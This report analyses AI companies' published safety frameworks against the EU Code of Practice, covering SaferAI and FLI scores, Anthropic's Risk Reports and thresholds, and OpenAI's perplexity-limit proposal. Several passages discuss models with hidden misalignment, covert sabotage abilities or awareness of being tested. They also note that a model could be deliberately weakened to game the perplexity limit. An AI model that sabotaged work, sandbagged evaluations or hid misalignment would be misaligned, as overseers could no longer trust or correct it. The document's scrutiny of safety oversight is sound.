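Some of these marks look generous. Meta earned 75 per cent for its list of catastrophic outcomes to prevent, and xAI earned 50 per cent for stating the scale of harm it focuses on. SaferAI defines a tolerance as an amount of risk, and Meta's list doesn't give one. A reader can't tell whether Meta would accept a 1-in-100 chance of one of these outcomes or only a 1-in-a-million chance.

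No company got more than 10 per cent for attaching probabilities to scenarios, and all twelve got zero for expressing tolerance as severity times probability. None documented a process for setting its tolerance. Only Google DeepMind got any marks on that criterion, because it mentions drawing on "relevant high-quality research" and on information shared within the industry. This earned it one of its four points on risk tolerance.

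SaferAI gave Google DeepMind the highest mark, 50 per cent, on whether a company shows that its safeguards keep the remaining risk below its tolerance. The mark is odd because Google DeepMind states almost no tolerance, and nobody can show that a risk is below an unstated limit. SaferAI was rewarding the reasoning that Google DeepMind does provide, such as why a model that speeds up AI research needs stronger protection against theft than one that helps with cyberattacks. Half of the companies got 10 per cent or less on this criterion, and SaferAI concluded that none had shown that its remaining risk was below its tolerance.

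SaferAI lowered some of Google DeepMind's marks partway through the study, when the company replaced version 2 of its framework with version 3. Version 2 compared a model's effect on AI research with the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024 and gave a doubling as an example. Version 3 refers only to "historical rates". It also merges two thresholds for cyberattacks into one and no longer names the three internal councils that review decisions. Version 3 introduced a section on risk acceptance criteria, but it made some thresholds harder to measure after the Code had called for measurable tiers.

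Companies may also have a legal reason to stay vague. According to SaferAI, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. A prosecutor could more easily check whether a company had kept a risk below 1 in 5,000 a year than whether it had kept the risk "acceptable".

### Which low marks would be failures under the Code

SaferAI notes that its criteria resemble parts of the Code, but it did not test whether companies comply. Some of its findings would be failures under Measure 4.1 and others would not:

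| What SaferAI found | Would it be a failure under Measure 4.1? |
|---|---|
| No company expresses its tolerance as severity times probability | No. The Code requires capability tiers and doesn't require a numerical limit on risk. |
| No company documents how it set its tolerance | Not in itself. A company must justify its criteria but doesn't have to consult anyone about them. |
| Eight of the twelve get 10 per cent or less for numerical capability thresholds | Often. A tier can be measurable without a number, but "meaningful" help is not measurable until the company specifies a test. |
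| Most companies leave out at least one major risk | Yes, if it is one of the Code's four specified risks. |
| No company shows that its safeguards keep the risk below a stated tolerance | Partly. A company must justify why its approach keeps risks acceptable, but it may do so in words. |

The clearest failures are the risks for which companies set no threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and xAI had none for manipulation, and Meta had none for loss of control. Anyone can verify these gaps by reading the frameworks, however they define "measurable". But covering the main known risks counts for only 5 per cent of SaferAI's total score.

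The two versions of the invented biological criterion from earlier show the opposite case, in which a low mark for numbers points to a serious weakness that the Code permits. The numerical version, with its limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, could earn up to 80 per cent for risk tolerance before any marks for process. The version in words could earn at most 27 per cent, although it covers the Code's clauses just as fully. SaferAI's preference for numbers is sensible here, because only the numerical version was sure to block the first release.

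Measure 4.2 allows a developer to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, which is stricter than most of the frameworks. SaferAI gave no company more than 50 per cent for its commitment to stop if safeguards fall short. OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical level until it has specified sufficient safeguards, which is easier than showing that they work. xAI writes that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves it free to keep the system running.

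SaferAI's scores barely measure whether companies meet the Code's other two requirements, a safety margin and a timeline estimate. SaferAI mentions safety margins only as a possible part of two broader criteria. It asks for forecasts as part of two criteria, one on safeguards against misaligned models and one on how much a model may improve after training, but it has no criterion devoted to timeline estimates. A company could therefore publish the full estimate the Code requires and gain few marks.

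A clear gap in a public framework doesn't prove that a company has broken its commitments under the Code. The company may not have signed the Code, and a signatory may give the AI Office a different document. Anthropic, for example, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but SaferAI graded Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive.

### How far to trust the scores

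Three of the six people who wrote the study, Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, also wrote the proposal it relies on, so they were grading companies on how closely they followed the assessors' own advice. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. SaferAI discloses this and defends its standard by pointing to practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. It calls the standard aspirational, so Anthropic's score of 34 per cent doesn't mean the company was doing a third of what was feasible in 2025.

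SaferAI graded whether a commitment was present, not its quality, so a company could score well with thresholds far too high to identify a dangerous model. SaferAI also did not grade what companies do in practice. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and risks, although its framework promised to share test results. SaferAI adds that Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks in xAI's draft framework, which xAI dropped a month later.

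A score can also understate a company's risk management, because the company may be more careful in private than in its published policy. SaferAI replies that companies should publish such commitments, and that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management.

Small differences in score mean little. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind. If the assessors had given Meta's commitment to stop development 25 per cent instead of 50, Meta's total would have dropped by

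0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 25 ≈ 0.8 points,

which is roughly the whole gap. That mark was debatable, since Meta stops only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. The study also contains some inconsistencies. Its summary praises Meta for defining its thresholds more clearly in numbers than other companies, but its table gives Meta zero for numerical thresholds.

The scores don't apply to the frameworks of 2023 and 2024, but SaferAI lists some later changes that lowered companies' scores, which suggests that the early versions were better in places. OpenAI's first framework had a process for finding unknown risks and required safety drills, and Anthropic's had a numerical safety buffer and a plan for pausing. SaferAI's list for OpenAI omits the change that matters most here, the removal of the company's limit on post-mitigation scores. SaferAI even gave OpenAI's 2025 framework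 75 per cent for its procedure for deciding whether to go ahead. That criterion covers how a company makes decisions and on what basis, and OpenAI describes its reports, advisers and decision-makers in detail, but an outsider still can't predict the decision from that description.

### The Future of Life Institute's comparison with the Code

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a broader scorecard, the AI Safety Index. An independent panel of experts graded eight companies for the winter edition, released on 2 December (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Safety frameworks were one of the six subjects graded. In tables from November 2025, the Future of Life Institute put a paraphrase of the Code's measures next to the corresponding parts of each company's framework. It gave no marks in these tables and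 did not rule on compliance. It found no public framework to compare for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (Zhipu AI).

The tables use SaferAI's vocabulary and some of its headings, so agreement between the two assessments is not fully independent evidence. Both found that companies stated most thresholds in words and rarely connected them to particular tests. The assessments disagree in three places.

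The assessors disagree about whether a capability threshold can express a risk tolerance. The Institute reads Anthropic's thresholds as a "qualitative boundary of acceptable risks", meaning the most risk that Anthropic will manage with its existing safeguards. SaferAI gave Anthropic only 25 per cent because Anthropic never defines "acceptable". The Institute's reading is closer to the Code, which builds its criteria on capability tiers. But the Institute's paraphrase of Measure 4.1 merges two requirements by referring to thresholds "for acceptable systemic risk". The Code requires a developer to define the tiers and to explain separately how those tiers determine what is acceptable. Anthropic's thresholds meet the first requirement much better than the second.

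The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI also read xAI's framework differently. The Institute credits xAI with numerical thresholds, including its limit of 1 in 20 for answers to restricted questions. SaferAI gave xAI zero for numerical safeguard thresholds and wrote that no company had any, giving a refusal rate above 99 per cent as an example of what was missing. xAI's limit is essentially a refusal rate above 95 per cent, so SaferAI appears to have missed it or read it very strictly. The Institute is right to count the limit as a threshold, and right to add that xAI doesn't connect it to any scenario of harm. Full marks for numerical safeguard thresholds would have raised xAI's overall score from SaferAI by less than one point.

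The Institute found no safeguard thresholds matching Meta's risk levels, while SaferAI gave Meta 75 per cent for its security thresholds and 10 per cent for its safeguards against misuse. Meta does specify who may have access to a model at each risk level. At the critical level, for example, only a small group of experts may. Whether this counts as a safeguard threshold or simply a safeguard depends on how one defines a threshold.

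On Measure 4.2, the Future of Life Institute mostly records who makes the decision. OpenAI's leaders still make it, though a board committee can reverse them. At Meta, an unnamed leadership team decides. The Institute notes that xAI's final framework still allows the benefits of a release to outweigh the risks a benchmark reveals, so xAI could release a model that fails a test. Z.ai has a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, but it has no public framework, so outsiders can't tell what that threshold is.

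### New grades in July 2026

The next edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026 and added Mistral. Its grades for safety frameworks put the five companies in almost the same order as SaferAI:

| Company | SaferAI, overall score for 2025 frameworks | Future of Life Institute, grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
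| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Only Meta and Google DeepMind change places. SaferAI had attributed a similar difference from the Institute's earlier ratings to the fact that other assessors also count safety research and model cards. That explanation fits the Institute's overall grades better than it fits this row, which covers only frameworks. But the two companies' SaferAI scores barely differed, and companies had revised their frameworks in the meantime.

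Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers for the July edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. SaferAI credits Anthropic with explaining this change at length in public, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done when they weakened their frameworks in 2025. But the 50 per cent that SaferAI gave Anthropic for its commitment to stop was for a policy that is no longer in force.

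## Developers' documents and EU enforcement in 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached AI R&D-4, the threshold for a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But Anthropic said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had already had the same problem with Opus 4.5.

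If a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic had to publish an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them. At the launch of Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 with the February announcement. This was a sensible way to handle the doubt, since the reports gave outsiders much of what an affirmative case would have. They also meant that crossing the threshold made little difference, and Anthropic dropped the threshold two weeks after the announcement.

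### Anthropic separates its plans from its advice

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping its own models' risks at acceptable levels, though a footnote allowed an exception if competitors were careless. Anthropic now argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the careless ones will determine the pace of development and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

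The policy therefore gives two sets of safeguards for each capability threshold. Anthropic plans to carry out one set whatever its competitors do, and recommends the other to the whole industry. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic still listed as its newest version on 2 December, they are roughly these:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
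|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical or biological weapons:** the model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| **Novel chemical or biological weapons:** the model can replace the rare experts such work needs | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
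| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings:** the model could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring, and on the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems won't commit such sabotage |
| **Automated research:** the model can replace top research teams or dramatically speed them up | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, better red-teaming and alignment tests, and reports with outside review | Strong arguments covering users backed by states, insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

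The recommendations are the closest Anthropic has come to describing an acceptable risk. They concern the risk that remains after safeguards and specify whose misuse a developer has to rule out. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

This may make little practical difference for known weapons and misaligned AI, because Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations for them. It gives no such assurance for novel weapons or automated research. For both, it recommends security at roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which would protect a model's weights against theft by states. For novel weapons, however, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which was not designed to stop theft by states.

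In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards by default and strengthens them if competitors do so too, or if it has a clear lead. Under the old policy, it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones.

An appendix commits Anthropic to delaying its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither commitment applies if competitors have comparable models and one of them cannot show it has contained the risk, which is the situation Anthropic had in mind when it rewrote the policy.

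Anthropic has also changed what it means by "catastrophic". In 2023, the word meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It now means "the most severe potential harms", such as threats to human existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The thresholds no longer mention nuclear weapons, radiological weapons or cyberattacks. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals and guess that Anthropic no longer considers these risks likely to be catastrophic by its definition.

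Their first reaction to the rewrite was "rather negative", but their opinion improved as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic had three options if it could not build adequate safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep its promise to pause and then use the exception in the footnote, which would tempt it to argue that each model added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

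This argument is persuasive about honesty but weaker about risk. Williams and Freund themselves expect that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise would have drawn scrutiny that a pessimistic report won't. They also list easy commitments that Anthropic could have made without worrying about competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before deploying models above a certain capability level.

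### Whether a Risk Report can replace a criterion

In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks. For each threat, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and considers whether a model has crossed a threshold. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. None of the three companies' early frameworks required an assessment of overall risk.

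The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. If a decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. Anthropic must also say openly when it considers its models a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. These rules improve on the 2024 footnote, which did not require a vote.

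Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how such an argument works. The part on misaligned AI has eight main claims. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that they are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that the company would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if they did have one. Anthropic lists ways it might be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes. It also had Claude review the assessment.

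To see what such an argument leaves open, put invented numbers on these three claims. Say there is a 1-in-100 chance of hidden misalignment, a 1-in-10 chance that a misaligned model has the covert abilities to act on it, and a 4-in-10 chance that the company fails to stop it. The chance of a catastrophe is then

1/100 × 1/10 × 4/10 = 1 in 2,500.

This figure is twice HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people, and Anthropic is writing about something far worse. Someone could still call it low. A reader who agrees with every step of the argument cannot tell whether the result is acceptable, because the policy sets no limit.

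The Code requires a developer to set risk acceptance criteria in its framework before the decision, and to explain in the Model Report why a particular model meets them. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports resemble Model Reports. A Risk Report can't replace criteria fixed in advance, because the company writes it when the models already exist and can adjust its idea of acceptable risk to fit them.

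In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The review shows the value of outside scrutiny, but version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy attached no consequence to it. An outside reviewer may publish a disagreement, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide.

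In August, Anthropic disclosed a mistake that outsiders could hardly have found. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for 11 months and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. The harm was probably slight, because contractors are a much smaller danger than the general public. But a calculation based on how often attackers beat a filter doesn't apply to conversations in which the filter isn't running, and the Code calls for a safety margin to cover this kind of failure. The episode also strengthens the case for the reports, because the gap might never have come to light under a policy with a fixed criterion and no regular review.

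Anthropic also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, attributes the change to incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is only for vetted users.) Anthropic released both, which may well have been right, but nobody outside the company could say what would have happened if the estimate had been "moderate". The worded version of the invented biological criterion earlier at least specified what would happen at a given level of risk.

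Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog, makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He finds that Anthropic several times "essentially concedes" his objections without changing its conclusions. He would also have liked the Trust to use the power it gained in April to request an outside review of the report. METR did review the misalignment section, but in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" because they had only the internal report to go on. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but made no redactions.

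On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

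This is some evidence that a company can pause without having promised to. Anthropic had added a sentence in April clarifying that it could pause even when its policy didn't require it. But a voluntary pause ends when the company is satisfied, which is even harder for outsiders to check than whether a risk is "acceptable". A criterion would have let customers, competitors and governments look up what has to be true before the model is released.

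### Measuring a doubling

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to write a measurable tier, even one that includes a number. Under the February version, a model reached the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers weren't sure what had to double, so Anthropic explained in April that it meant the pace at which AI systems' overall abilities improve, not its researchers' productivity. The two can differ a lot because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress.

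Since July, there have been two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the pace of progress has doubled, or that Anthropic expects it to. The baseline for the doubling is the fastest pace the company saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much, or the pace it would otherwise expect, whichever is higher. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, in a way that would probably lead to still faster progress.

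In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold total improvement (3 × 3). Two years of such progress in one year would be an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

Anthropic's July revision also clarified that the threshold depends on the overall pace of progress relative to the baseline, not relative to a world without AI. Suppose that progress would have slowed to 0.6 times the baseline without AI tools, perhaps because good ideas were running out, and that the tools double it to 1.2. A model would not have reached the threshold, because the overall pace is only 1.2 times the baseline. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace doesn't look like that. This choice is defensible. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

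The revision took effect one week before 15 July, the date of the models that the August report covers. In the public version of that report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

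At Anthropic's example rate, a factor of 1.97 means that effective compute grows by

9^1.97 ≈ 76

in a year, compared with 81 at the threshold. No method for estimating the pace of AI progress can reliably tell these apart. A safety margin of just 2 per cent would have put the indicator over the line, since 1.97 × 1.02 is slightly more than 2. One indicator doesn't settle whether the threshold as a whole was met, but this is what margins are for, and the policy does not apply one.

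METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but disagrees with the company about its "early warning threshold", finding it plausible that the models had crossed it. AP (2026) summed up METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, as finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

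Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment and the text of the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Days later, Anthropic decided that its next model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected strongly, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

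The disagreement is partly about words, because a 1.9-fold speed-up of research isn't the same quantity as a doubling of overall progress. It is also about whether the trend would lead to further acceleration, which requires a forecast. So the company, a friendly evaluator and a hostile critic could reach different verdicts from broadly the same facts, even though the threshold contains a number, a baseline and a worked example.

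Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has no number. Anthropic rewrote it in May, describing the danger much more clearly but not the test for whether a model reaches the threshold. A model must now be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish. Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm from "far beyond" COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse.

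Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2 on research problems, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. No team's report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders thought that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the work, up from 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have changed the conclusion, and called such judgements "ultimately a function of vibes". Anthropic would have answered his question if it had written down a number, such as 6 out of 10, before the exercise.

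### A limit based on perplexity

A proposal from OpenAI would avoid vague wording almost completely. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing a limit. The limits would be measured by perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed.

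Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to the word that actually comes next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is

(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(1/3) = (1/64)^(1/3) = 1/4,

so the perplexity is 4. Loosely speaking, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

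This measure is attractive as a tier because it is one number on a continuous scale, and anyone with access to the model's probabilities and an agreed text can recompute it without deciding what "significantly" means. Developers also have long experience with such measures, and in 2024 Anthropic planned to use them to schedule its tests.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it to measure capabilities would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks.

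These objections are connected. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to write software, use tools and carry out long projects. The later training can make a model far more useful, and more dangerous, without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company at the perplexity limit could therefore put its computing power into reinforcement learning and continue training its models, which could learn to hack without any change in their perplexity score.

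The limit would also be unusually easy to game. Companies normally want high benchmark scores, which they can get only by building a capable model or cheating. A company near this limit would want its model to look worse, and it takes no skill to make a model slightly worse at predicting a particular set of texts. Keeping the test texts secret would help, but a company could still weaken the model's predictions in general while leaving its useful abilities mostly intact.

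Perplexity is also a poor measure of any particular harm. Two models with the same score could differ completely in the information they can provide about viruses, so a developer would still need separate tiers for the risks that the Code specifies. OpenAI's proposal would not change the other half of the criterion. As has been the case since 2023, someone would still have to decide which safeguards are "adequate" for passing a limit.

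Anthropic's doubling threshold describes something that people have good reason to fear, but nobody can measure it well enough. Perplexity is easy to measure but only loosely connected to the danger, a problem xAI had already run into with its limit on dishonesty under pressure. A measure like perplexity might work better as a trigger for closer testing, as in Anthropic's old schedule. An error would then lead to some unnecessary tests or a late one, and the decision to proceed would rest on something else.

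### A second framework for the law

Anthropic now has two frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework. It published the Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. This framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. For each, it sorts models' capabilities into tiers and describes the matching safeguards. Anthropic says it wants to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the most serious dangers and will deal with legal requirements elsewhere.

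This division makes the definitions of catastrophe and the coverage of cyberattacks inconsistent. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Responsible Scaling Policy reserves the word for threats to humanity's existence or the stability of global systems. An attack that killed 5,000 people would be 100 times over SB 53's casualty threshold but might not count as catastrophic under the Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework has tiers for cyberattacks, while the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for them. Mowshowitz thinks it odd to leave them out "even now".

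In practice, the two overlap. Anthropic tested its September models under both and published the results together, using the Code's vocabulary. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than earlier models, Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" for its filters, which would keep blocking some harmless requests. This filter setting provides a margin against the failure of a safeguard, and users could notice it. The Code, however, asks for a margin in the comparison between a risk and the criterion for accepting it.

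The main public frameworks compare as follows on the three things that the Code added:

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers based on capabilities | Yes, for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. Cyberattacks are in the compliance framework. | Yes, for weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement | Yes, for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
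| A safety margin in the decision | None stated | None stated | None stated, though staff consider two of the Code's three uncertainties |
| An estimate of when models will exceed the current tier | None | None | None |

Anthropic does publish target dates for its safeguards. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, new in version 3.0, lists goals that the company calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". One goal, with a target date of 1 January 2027, was to find weaknesses in its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for discovering jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and met the goal on 6 October.

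This goal had a deadline, a comparison that staff could carry out, and a stated level of confidence ("moderate"), so Anthropic can evidently write a checkable target. It would take little more effort to state when the company expects to reach each threshold.

Cotra reports that Anthropic told prospective investors, in the filing for its stock market launch, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. This is the nearest thing to a public timeline estimate, but like OpenAI's warning about "upcoming" models in 2025, it gives neither a date nor a probability. Securities law gives a company strong reasons to mention such things to investors. The Code gives it a similar reason to tell the AI Office, but not the public.

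### What the AI Office can see and do

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission only gained the power to enforce them, through its AI Office, on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

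The Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. A request is a modest step, but a developer that answers with incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

The Office also starts with more information than the public has, because signatories of the Code give it their frameworks with only the redactions that national security law requires. Each "none" in the table above therefore describes only the public document. OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic may have given the Office a margin of a specified size and a forecast with probabilities without outsiders knowing.

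Confidential documents can also be less reassuring than public ones. In the private version of its August report, Anthropic was less confident than in the public version that its research had not doubled in speed. Someone who read only the public version would have thought the company was safely below its threshold, while the private version gave reason to ask more questions. Secrecy can therefore hide how close a model is to failing a criterion, as well as the criterion itself.

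OpenAI published an account in July 2026 of how its practices match the Code. Such an account may help readers navigate a company's documents, but the company's view of its own compliance doesn't bind the AI Office.

Under the Code, the Office now reviews developers' acceptance criteria, but this is awkward because each developer still writes its own definitions. Williams and Freund make the same criticism of Anthropic's new policy. They say the company is "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

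The AI Office can object if a developer's criteria are too vague. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. If the company gave the Office nothing more precise, it's hard to see how its risk tiers would count as measurable. Its compliance framework may well be more precise. The Office can ask about this, and unlike METR, it can use what it learns in a decision without the company's permission.

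The AI Office receives every new version of a signatory's framework, so keeping dated copies would be useful. Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold for automated research in April and July, and of its threshold for novel weapons in May. Each change had a plausible reason, but the Office could compare the versions with the test results the company had at the time to see which model would have crossed the threshold under the old wording.
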